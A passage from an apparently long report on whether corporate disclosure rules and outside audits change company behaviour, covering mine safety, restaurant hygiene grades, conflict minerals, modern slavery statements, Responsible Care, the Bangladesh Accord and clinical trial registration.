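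Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies, which had a duty to disclose, with mines whose owners had no such duty. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarises their results for 151 registered owners. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Labour productivity also fell. Evidence from share prices and mutual funds' holdings suggests that investors became more aware of safety.

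Citations are also harder to manipulate than the figures in the toxics inventory, because government inspectors issue them. The mines' productivity fell too, which better paperwork alone would not explain. The main weakness is that SEC-registered companies differ from other mine owners, for example in size and press attention, and might have become safer after 2010 for other reasons.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

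On 16 January 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Inspectors set the grade by taking points off a score of 100 for violations such as rodent droppings or staff not washing their hands. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, that customers had moved towards cleaner restaurants, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California.

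The illness result probably became the most influential finding in disclosure research, and *Full Disclosure* treated restaurant grades as a model for other policies. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

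Jin and Leslie's finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced foodborne illness in Los Angeles does not hold up. They used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and found that Southern California had one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks just before the original data began. Illness peaked around 1994, and the main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore already falling from an unusual peak when the grades were introduced, while Northern California, which made up much of the comparison group, had no such peak. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

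Ho and colleagues then reran the original analysis on the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. The model estimated that these hypothetical grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 24% to 27%, the same as its estimate for the real grades in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in Jin and Leslie's model. Jin and Leslie had used admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as an additional comparison because they reasoned that restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect them. But outside Los Angeles, the model forced food-borne and other digestive admissions to follow a single trend, although one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues let the trends differ and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared. After January 1998, food-borne admissions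 were about 17% lower in both places.

That estimate of zero has a wide margin of error. The data could easily miss a real reduction of 10%, because food-borne illness puts few people in hospital and the number varies from year to year. The data therefore don't rule out a health benefit from grades, but they remove the reason for believing in a large one.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply of the same title, maintain that illness in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but agree that it did not compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and that San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as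 Hartford is from New York. Los Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants, which inspectors visited once or twice a year, so any benefit should have built up gradually and appeared first in the county itself. But the model shows a drop of the same size across the whole region within the first three months, which the egg ranch explains much better than the grades do.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings that scores rose and customers responded, and say they have no evidence against them. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, supports this part of the cycle, from the diner's choice to the restaurant's response. When Yelp showed hygiene scores on restaurants' pages, intentions to buy from low scorers fell by 12% compared with higher scorers. A warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%,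 and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get another.

### What usable disclosures have in common

Four features recur in the disclosures that seem to have changed decisions: a standard measure, a known user, a place where that user already looks, and consequences for the company when the figures are bad. The evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others.

A standard measure lets people compare companies without being experts. In 1989 investors could rank manufacturers because all of them had reported pounds of the same chemicals for the same year. Hospital errors are harder to compare. It can take a long investigation to tell a mistake from an unpreventable complication, so a hospital that reports more errors may just be more candid. Fung and colleagues argue that only a government can compel a common measure, format and timetable. Campaigners have partly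 got round this by writing the form themselves, as CDP does with its climate questionnaire. But a standard measure may seem more important than it is, because researchers can hardly study disclosures that lack one.

The people who use published information to change company decisions are often not the ones the law's drafters had in mind. Congress meant the toxics inventory for communities, but the clearest reaction came from investors and reporters. Where residents have used the data, they have often had help from environmental groups, which turned it into factory rankings searchable by zip code. Users also need a real choice. Diners and shareholders can easily go elsewhere, but workers exposed to a labelled chemical mostly can't. The water reports are an exception, since they seem to have influenced suppliers whose customers had no alternative.

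The mine study gives the best evidence that the place of publication matters, because only the location of the information changed. Investors already read financial reports, and diners already walk past the restaurant window or look at Yelp. Timing also matters, since a home buyer needs to know about the factory before signing the contract.

Companies respond when published information harms them, even if they aren't fined. The harm can be a lower share price, a few empty restaurant tables or an embarrassing letter to every customer. In the model of disclosure under pressure, campaigners made silence more damaging. Here the company has to publish, and a bad record is what harms it. This gives companies a reason to improve their record, but also a reason to make it look better than it is. The water suppliers who took extra samples and the manufacturers who changed their estimating methods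 were responding to the same pressure as the companies that cleaned up.

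## How disclosure turns into box-ticking

Box-ticking takes less effort than improving a company's record or making it look better than it is. In the model of disclosure under pressure, a company that publishes a box-ticking report avoids most of the penalty for silence, s, because it can point to a document. It also avoids most of the cost of disclosing, c, because the document reveals little.

Some companies tick the box by publishing only the harmless part of the record. Some write statements so vague that they would fit any company. Others have a duty to report but can't fulfil it in substance, or don't need to.

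### Publishing the harmless part

*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) measured selective disclosure at 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. It compared the share of a company's environmental impacts that the company reported with the share of its environmental damage that the reported impacts caused. A larger gap meant more selective disclosure. Suppose a cement maker has ten kinds of impact, and its carbon emissions do 70% of the damage. If it reports only the other nine, it covers 90% of the impacts but 30% of the damage, a gap of 60 percentage points. A company that publishes nothing has a gap of zero, so the measure detects misleading reports but not a failure to report.

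Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed, especially in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to international norms. Cement makers are widely known to emit carbon, so people will notice if one leaves out its emissions figure, whereas a company whose main harm is less obvious can omit that harm more safely. The study can't show that scrutiny caused the difference, since countries with active campaigners and journalists also differ in other ways, including how much their laws require heavy polluters to report.

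A badly designed reporting scheme can make it easy for companies to report only their good results. Under a 1992 energy law, the US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry of greenhouse gas reductions, in which a company could report a single project and leave out the rest of its operations. Suppose a power company saves 200,000 tonnes of emissions by capturing gas from a landfill, but emits an extra million tonnes that year by burning more coal. It could truthfully report a reduction of 200,000 tonnes.

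*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the emissions cuts that companies reported to a voluntary registry with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported cuts while their emissions rose, and nonparticipants' emissions fell. In early results described in the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, emissions rose at about 60% of participants.

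Some of these companies were probably just growing, and Kim and Lyon found no significant effect of participation on carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of output. So the registry may not have attracted unusually dirty companies, but it misled anyone who used it to find out which power companies were cutting their emissions.

### Conflict minerals: a duty few companies could fulfil

Tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold go into phones, cars, aircraft and jewellery. Some of the supply comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups profit from the trade, for instance by charging miners for access to the mines. In the late 2000s campaign groups, notably Global Witness and the Enough Project, pressed electronics companies to find out whether their purchases were funding the fighting, and lobbied the US Congress to require such checks.

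Congress did so in section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the same law that put mine-safety records into financial reports. The SEC adopted the detailed rule in 2012, and companies first filed in 2014. The law doesn't ban buying the minerals. One of its sponsors hoped the filings would help consumers and investors make better-informed decisions.

A company must establish whether its products need any of the four minerals. If they do, it must make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by sending its suppliers a questionnaire. If the answers suggest that the minerals may have come from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries, and not from scrap, the company must carry out due diligence by tracing where the minerals came from and who handled them, and file a conflict minerals report on what it did and found.

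Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, analysed all the conflict minerals reports from 2014 and 2015, about 1,300 a year. Almost 80% of the companies could not determine which country their minerals came from, and only about 1% could certify that their products were free of conflict minerals. Companies that operated in more countries, or had larger and more dispersed supply chains, were less likely to be able to vouch for their products.

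Global Witness and Amnesty International's *Digging for Transparency* (2015) examined 100 of the first filings and judged that almost 80% fell short of the law's minimum requirements. Sarfaty's *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains* (2015) found strong due diligence in only about 7% of those it examined. Both judgements depend on what the reader counts as adequate, and the two campaign groups had fought for the law, but Kim and Davis's count rests on the companies' own statements.

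Companies often really didn't know where their minerals came from. Once a smelter has refined ore from several mines, nobody can tell from the metal which mines it came from. A manufacturer may be many suppliers removed from the smelter, and one industry source told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that a company may deal with about 1,000 suppliers. Some suppliers don't reply, and others list the smelters behind everything they sell, not just what the customer bought. Programmes that audit smelters often withhold the countries of origin because the smelters treat them as commercial secrets.

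Companies also had little reason to learn more. A company that breaks the rule in bad faith may face liability under securities law, but one that honestly says it could not determine the origin of its minerals faces little risk. Once most of an industry has made the same admission, it does very little harm to a company's reputation either. This is the opposite of unravelling, in which each company that discloses makes the others' silence look worse.

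In *The Conflict Minerals Experiment*, Schwartz (2016) blamed the thin reports on the law, the SEC's rules and the companies' own efforts. GAO's yearly samples of the filings show that reporting improved a little afterwards.

| Companies' filings | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a preliminary finding on the minerals' origin | 49% | 63% |
| After due diligence, could not determine the origin | 67% | 62% |
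| After due diligence, could not say whether armed groups benefited | about 97% | about 85% |

The figures for 2015 come partly from GAO (2016) and those for 2023 from GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), its final report on the law. The estimates can be off by up to ten percentage points, so the fall from 67% to 62% may not be real. Every company in the 2023 sample that could say whether its minerals had benefited armed groups said they had not. Perhaps only companies with clean supply chains could trace them, but a company that found a problem would also have had good reason to call its findings inconclusive.

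### A court ruling and a retreat from enforcement

The original rule required a company to describe products it couldn't clear as "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" and to post that description on its website. In April 2014, a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* but struck down the label as compelled speech that violated the First Amendment. The judges thought the phrase went beyond a fact about a product and made the company confess some moral responsibility for the war. xAI, an AI developer, has since brought a free-speech challenge to a California law on training data.

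The SEC staff responded within weeks. Companies no longer had to label their products, and they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call them "DRC conflict free", so a company could avoid paying for an audit by not making that claim. In 2023 seven of the 1,017 companies that filed included an audit. None of the 100 filings that GAO read closely used the label. The auditor gives an opinion only on whether the company designed its inquiries according to a recognised framework and described them accurately, not on whether the minerals paid for weapons.

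In April 2017, after the final judgment, the staff went further and announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that filed only the short form describing their country-of-origin inquiry, without due diligence or a conflict minerals report. The commissioners could still act against such companies, but Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that the staff's position remains in place. Democratic Representatives Waters and Moore (2017) objected that companies' due diligence had been improving each year.

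Most companies did not stop then, though they could have. Law firm Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End* attributes this to uncertainty about the staff's statement and a reluctance to change something that worked. Some industry sources told GAO that companies also feared losing business. But the number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, before rising slightly in 2023. Mergers and companies leaving the stock market explain part of the fall, and some companies may have decided that nobody would punish them for not filing.

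Conflict minerals reports have therefore proved fairly durable, but most still don't show where the minerals came from. The useful part is the list of smelters that many companies attach. Independent auditors check smelters much as inspectors check clothing factories, and the largest programme publishes the names of those that pass.

*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) uses these lists from the filings of 2014 to 2018. The share of certified smelters rose gradually, and it rose more at companies whose filings people downloaded more often from the SEC's website. More companies also bought from a smelter, directly or indirectly, once it was certified. Famous companies attract both downloads and other kinds of pressure, so the downloads may not be the cause. Still, this is good evidence that some companies changed what they bought,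 including in years when most could not name a country of origin.

### What happened in Congo

The law's purpose was to weaken armed groups by reducing their income. GAO compared violence before and after July 2010 in the parts of eastern Congo the law was likely to affect most and in less affected parts. It found no sign that violence had fallen through 2022. Violence had spread around small-scale gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month was 43% to 95% higher than before the law.

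This is partly because gold is easy to smuggle and hard to trace, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule doesn't cover. Armed groups that could no longer profit from tin or tantalum could turn to gold instead.

Miners may have been hurt as well. In a 2023 study cited by GAO, Jeffrey Bloem found that employment at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in his data fell by 42% to 51%. Men who lose their wages have more reason to join a militia, and Bloem estimated that the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016.

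It is hard to say how much of this the disclosure law caused. Soon after Congress acted, Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. GAO, following earlier studies, used that ban to help define the most affected territories. Its estimates therefore include the effect of a sudden ban on people's work, which differs from the effect of annual filings that began almost four years later. The SEC disagreed with some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results.

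Baik and colleagues separated the two periods by starting their count after the first filings. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares 55 kilometres across and compared mining areas with other areas, inside and outside the countries the law covers, from 2010 to 2019. Conflicts in the mining areas of the covered countries fell by about 35% relative to elsewhere. In eastern Congo, conflicts decreased after 2014 where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, and there was weak evidence that they increased where gold mines were common.

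These results conflict less than they seem to. The squares record large industrial mines, which usually have guards, while GAO studied the small-scale mines where armed groups interfere most. Baik and colleagues also measured the 35% fall against 2010 to 2014, when, by other researchers' estimates, the law had already increased violence, so part of the fall could be a return to normal. Both studies found the worst results around gold. Most plausibly, the law did harm at first and later made some tin, tantalum and tungsten mines safer, while the problem at gold mines grew.

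Defenders can point to other changes on the ground. The Enough Project estimated that armed groups controlled only a third of the mines for these minerals by 2014, according to *US mulls scaling back ‘conflict minerals’ rule*, though insurgents or government soldiers were still involved in about 65% of gold mines. Households near mines with tracing schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, but did not report feeling safer. Experts told GAO they would never have expected a disclosure rule alone to reduce violence much, because neighbouring states, ethnic tension and weak government also contribute to the conflict.

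The tracing schemes also suffer from box-ticking. Workers bag ore from an approved mine and attach a numbered tag. In 2022 Global Witness, which had campaigned for companies to check their supply chains, reported that the most widely used scheme had let minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, carry tags from approved ones. A buyer in the United States could therefore have had complete paperwork for ore that had funded the fighting.

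The law's opponents now cite GAO's findings. In June 2026 the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked the president to end, revise or waive the rule. They used a 2015 estimate that companies spent $709 million and six million staff hours complying with it. That averages about $540,000 for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in the first year, a high cost for a report that ends in "unable to determine". The committee had voted 30 to 24 in January for a bill to repeal the requirements.

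### Modern slavery statements: a duty to say something

The American rule requires companies to report facts they often can't get, whereas section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires facts that any company has. Section 54 covers commercial organisations that do business in the UK and have a turnover of £36 million or more. Each must publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery out of its business and supply chains, or state that it has taken no such steps. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its homepage. The Act lists six topics that a statement "may" cover, including risks, training and the effectiveness of the company's efforts, but requires none of them.

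Compliance is poor, even though the duty is light. Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, who reviewed the Act for the government in 2019, reported an estimate that 40% of the companies it covered were not complying at all. Such estimates are rough, partly because it is hard to establish which companies the duty covers. A 2022 study of 100 major companies for the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's accounting regulator, found that about one in ten had published no statement, and that only a third of the published statements were clear and easy to read. Large listed companies presumably comply more often than the private firms that make up much of the total, which would explain most of the difference between the two noncompliance rates.

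The home secretary can ask the High Court to order a company to publish a statement, but the Act sets no fines, and no home secretary had used the power by the time a House of Lords committee reviewed the Act in 2024. A company could comply with such an order by publishing a statement that it had taken no steps.

In 2020 the government promised to make the listed topics compulsory, set a single deadline and extend the duty to large public bodies. It opened a voluntary public register of statements in 2021, but the promised legislation did not follow. New guidance in 2025 described good reporting in more detail but did not change the duty. That July, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended import controls on goods made with forced labour and a duty on companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and act on them, in addition to reporting.

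There is contrary evidence from California, which also requires companies to disclose how they check their suppliers for human rights abuses. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022) reports that companies under the law did more checking and that their suppliers' human rights record improved. The effects were stronger where companies faced more pressure from campaign groups. A weak duty can apparently do some good if somebody reads the statements and presses companies about them.

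### How to spot box-ticking

A quick test for boilerplate is whether the text could belong to any of the company's competitors once its name is covered. "We are committed to responsible sourcing and expect our suppliers to share our values" could come from any of them, whereas "Of 240 smelters in our supply chain, 31 have no certificate, and we stopped buying from four" lets readers check the numbers and ask about the 31 uncertified smelters.

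Before opening a report, it also helps to write down the worst harm that a company of this kind could do, and then to check whether the report covers it. A cement maker's report that has a page on office recycling but no total for carbon emissions is inadequate, however long it is. Company-wide totals matter for other subjects too, because a list of successful projects can hide an overall increase in harm. Without such totals, power companies in the US registry could report falling emissions while their real emissions rose.

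A report on a large supply chain that mentions no problems is also suspect. Companies that check thousands of suppliers will find problems at some of them, so either the checks were probably weak or the problems were left out. A report that describes a process but not its results deserves similar suspicion. A company that sent out a questionnaire, for example, should be able to give the response rate.

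Last year's report is often the most revealing document to compare with this year's. Paragraphs repeated word for word suggest that nobody reviewed the issue again, and a figure that has been dropped or redefined has usually got worse.

These signs can mislead. An honest company with a thousand suppliers might have to write "We could not determine the origin", and readers who punish it for that will teach it to be vaguer next time. A better sign is whether the part it can't account for shrinks each year. A company can also pass all these tests by inventing its figures, and careful reading won't reveal this.

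## Outside checks: auditors, journals and binding agreements

Catching an invented figure requires someone who can examine the evidence behind the report. An outside check is an examination of a company's claims by someone the company cannot overrule. Much of what companies call auditing does not meet this definition. When judging a check, it helps to ask who pays for it, what the checker can see, what becomes public and what happens after a bad finding.

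### An industry that graded itself

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the US industry's output, started a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people, apart from those living near a plant, didn't distinguish between one chemical company and another, so accidents at the worst companies hurt the reputation of them all.

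According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), members of the programme signed up to six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should set up but included no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year on a form signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

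Scholars disagreed about whether this could work. Some expected companies to learn from each other and feel embarrassed in front of their peers, while others expected dirty companies to join for cover and complete the paperwork without making a real effort.

King and Lenox tested this with toxicity-weighted emissions. For each industry segment and year, they estimated typical emissions for a plant of a given size and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. From 1990 to 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the years studied, but members kept improving at their old pace while non-members sped up.

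The slower improvement is less certain than it looks, because the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. But that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, accounted for the fact that companies choose whether to join. If local politicians pressure a company's plant in New Jersey, the company becomes more likely to join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member too, even though nobody in Louisiana has pressured it. Using this kind of variation among 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The average plant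 was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year at the time.

Membership would wrongly look harmful if the company responded to the pressure by moving dirty work from New Jersey to Louisiana. The size of the estimate also changed between drafts. An earlier one, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no average reduction in pollution per employee, with a rise of 7% to 9% in some versions of the analysis. The conclusion that the programme didn't cut pollution is fairly safe, but the 15.9% increase is much less certain.

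Members may have done better on accidents. Estimates for the same years range from 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. An explosion damages the company's own plant, so managers have a reason to follow good safety advice even when nobody checks. They have less reason to cut pollution, because much of the harm falls on the neighbours.

The programme also seems to have given the industry the protection it wanted. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and that this harm shrank once the industry had set up its programme. Memories of Bhopal were also fading by then, which may explain part of the drop.

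### Adding an auditor

An industry representative responded to King and Lenox by telling the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modernised management system had replaced the programme's old codes. From 2005 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, required members to have an independent auditor certify that system. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

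The change made a good test because researchers could compare members before and after 2005 with chemical plants outside the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared accidents at 1,136 facilities. Neither study found a statistically significant effect. They could have missed a small improvement, but the industry had presented certification as a remedy, and a large improvement should have shown up in at least one of them.

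The most likely reason is that auditors check whether a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, not whether its emissions are low or falling, so a plant can pass while its pollution rises. The auditors' independence is also limited. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* calls for an independent third-party audit, but the audit must follow the council's own procedures. ABS Group, a certifier, promises "the flexibility to meet the needs of our clients" in its brochure *RCMS & RC14001*. Those clients are the companies it audits, and an auditor that fails too many of them may lose them to a rival.

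US laws and regulations also covered about three quarters of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so certification may have added little to what companies already had to do.

Self-policing can still be more than symbolic. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Presumably frequent inspection makes it risky for any company to neglect its promise, and a company that signs up to escape a penalty has what it wanted once it has signed.

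Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Campaigners who accept a promise of self-policing from an industry's worst performer are therefore relying on the company least likely to keep it.

Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-policing. The industry's body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has twice shared its assessment of a member with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox point out that nuclear operators were also fewer than chemical companies and competed less, which made it easier for them to discipline each other.

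### Factory audits and the Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building outside Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Most of them worked in its garment factories, which supplied foreign brands. Private auditors had visited at least two of those factories on behalf of buyers, and the orders had continued. The auditors checked things such as working hours, child labour and fire drills. Their brief did not include the strength of the building, whose owner had added floors without a permit.

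Lack of information was only part of the problem. The day before the collapse, an engineer saw cracks and said the building was unsafe. A bank and the shops on the lower floors stayed shut, but factory managers ordered their workers back in, and the engineer had no power to stop them.

In a private audit of this kind, a buyer or the factory pays, and whoever commissioned the report owns it. Workers and the factory's other customers rarely see it. A buyer that dislikes the result can take its orders elsewhere without telling anyone why.

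The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which brands and unions signed within weeks of the collapse, worked differently at almost every step. It was a five-year contract, and the brands paid for it in proportion to how much they bought from the country. Engineers checked each factory's structure, wiring and fire safety, and the Accord published their reports along with repair plans and deadlines. A factory that refused to make repairs risked losing the business of every signatory brand. Brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the work, and if a brand failed to do its part, a union could take it to binding arbitration.

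According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history of the scheme, 40 brands and retailers signed at first, and 220 had joined by July 2015. In 2016 the global unions that had signed brought arbitration cases against two brands. Both settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it to pay for repairs at its suppliers. Even a few cases like these matter, because they show every other signatory that the unions can enforce the contract.

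The first round of inspections, at about 1,100 factories, found more than 80,000 hazards. By 2018 factories had repaired about 85% of these, far more than any earlier audit scheme had shown. But the repair rate doesn't show how many factories were safe. If every factory had 70 hazards and repaired 60, the rate would be 86%, but no factory would have finished. Unlocking a fire door takes a minute, while strengthening a column can take months, so the last few repairs may also be the most important.

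Factory owners and the government disliked having a foreign-run inspectorate, and a Bangladeshi court moved to close its office. In May 2019 the Accord agreed with the manufacturers' association to hand its work to a new national body, the RMG Sustainability Council, according to *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* by IndustriALL, one of the global unions. The council took over in June 2020. Manufacturers sit on its board alongside brands and unions, so the owners of the inspected factories now have a say in how the inspectorate runs. They can't overrule it alone, but it is less of an outside check than the original.

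Brands and unions renewed their binding contract in 2021 as the International Accord, which can extend to other countries, after a campaign described in *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2021). In September 2026 the International Accord announced its 300th brand, the most any version has had. Those brands buy from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. More than 100 brands have signed the Pakistan agreement that took effect in January 2026, but IndustriALL reports that four others, including Hugo Boss, do not intend to.

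Repairs are still incomplete. In April 2026 the International Accord acknowledged that hundreds of factories in Bangladesh had yet to fix all the hazards found in them. Brands and unions were then preparing to negotiate an extension of the Bangladesh agreement beyond 31 December 2026. In September at least nine people died in a gas explosion and fire at a factory in Ashulia, near Dhaka, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026). A plan to let workers use the Accord's complaints system for wages and overtime as well as safety has been on hold since February.

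The Accord also covers only the signatories' suppliers. In 2025, a fire in Dhaka's Mirpur district killed at least 16 people behind locked exits, in premises that no signatory had listed as a supplier.

### Journals that refused unregistered trials

Drug companies misled readers in a different way, through selective disclosure, which requires no false figures. If 20 trials test a drug that does nothing, about one will show a statistically significant difference by luck alone. A company that publishes only that trial can report it accurately and still mislead doctors, because they don't know about the other 19.

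Registration removes that cover. Before the first patient joins, the researchers state on a public register what the trial will test and which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. If the results never appear, anyone can see that they are missing. In terms of Dye's model, the audience then knows that the company has the information.

Doctors had argued for years, without much success, that clinical trials should be registered. In September 2004 the editors of a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial starting after 1 July 2005 only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling patients. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. Between May and October 2005 the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714.

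Companies badly wanted to publish in the journals, since publication helps persuade doctors to prescribe a drug. The journals also acted together, so a company couldn't simply take its paper to another one. An editor could check compliance in a minute by looking up a number.

Checking whether the published paper matched the register took more work, and editors often didn't do it. For *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials that five top journals published over six weeks. They found that 58 had left out outcomes the researchers had promised to report or had added new ones without saying so.

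Still, registration may have changed trial results. Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, once registration had become the rule for such trials. Better standard care may explain part of the drop, since it leaves a new drug less room to help. But the drop is also consistent with the idea that researchers who must name their main outcome in advance have fewer chances to pick a flattering one afterwards.

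A journal can't force a company to publish. In 2007 Congress passed a law that requires sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data, whether or not a journal prints them. It allows fines of up to $10,000 a day. In 2013 researchers, medical journals and charities started a campaign called AllTrials to press companies and universities to register every trial and report the results. The drug company GSK signed up within weeks.

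The law's detailed rules took effect in January 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the 4,209 trials whose results had since come due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them and, counting late reports, for 64%. Companies did considerably better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they have staff whose job is to meet regulators' deadlines. The compliance rate had stopped improving by the middle of 2018.

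DeVito and colleagues could measure this because the register is public and shows the relevant dates. Their group at Oxford also runs a website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, which lists each sponsor with overdue results and adds up the fines the government could have charged. A trial one year overdue could cost its sponsor $3.65 million. But the Food and Drug Administration, which enforces the rule against most sponsors, did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful and had fined nobody.

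### What each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | Who pays the checker | What the checker can see | What becomes public | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, first version | No outside checker | The company's own assessment | Membership | Advice from the association |
| Responsible Care, certified | The company | Its management system | That it has a certificate | The certificate is at risk |
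| Private factory audit | A buyer or the factory | Working conditions during a visit | Usually nothing | A buyer may leave |
| Bangladesh Accord | Brands jointly | Structure, wiring and fire safety | Reports and repair plans | Repair, or loss of all signatory brands |
| Medical journals | The journals | The trial's public registration | The registration | No publication |
| US trial-results law | Taxpayers | Whether results arrived, and when | Results and dates | Usually nothing, at most a letter |

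The industry paid the Accord's inspectors, an arrangement that critics of auditing tend to focus on, but no single brand or factory could replace them. A certifier or private auditor, by contrast, can lose the contract by being strict. If companies must pay for their own checks, it therefore matters more that someone else chooses the checker. The same applies to the outside reviewers of AI developers' risk reports.

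An industry programme needs the backing of a regulator that inspects members and can act on the programme's findings. It also needs to measure results. Responsible Care checked whether a company had a system for cutting pollution, even though the toxics inventory already contained companies' own figures for what they released.

A binding agreement needs so many of a factory's customers to sign that losing them would ruin the factory. Someone outside the companies must also have the right to enforce it, which is why the unions' signatures mattered as much as the brands'. The weakness of such an agreement is that it expires. Campaigners have had to win the Accord again every few years, and brands can leave at each renewal.

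To be effective, gatekeepers such as journals must control something companies need and have a rule that is easy to check. They can change behaviour within months, as the journal editors did in 2005, but only among companies that want what they control. A law can reach the other companies if someone enforces it. If nobody does, a public record of overdue disclosures still lets campaigners do some of the regulator's work. The trials tracker provides such a record without requiring companies' permission.

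## Why voluntary disclosure stops

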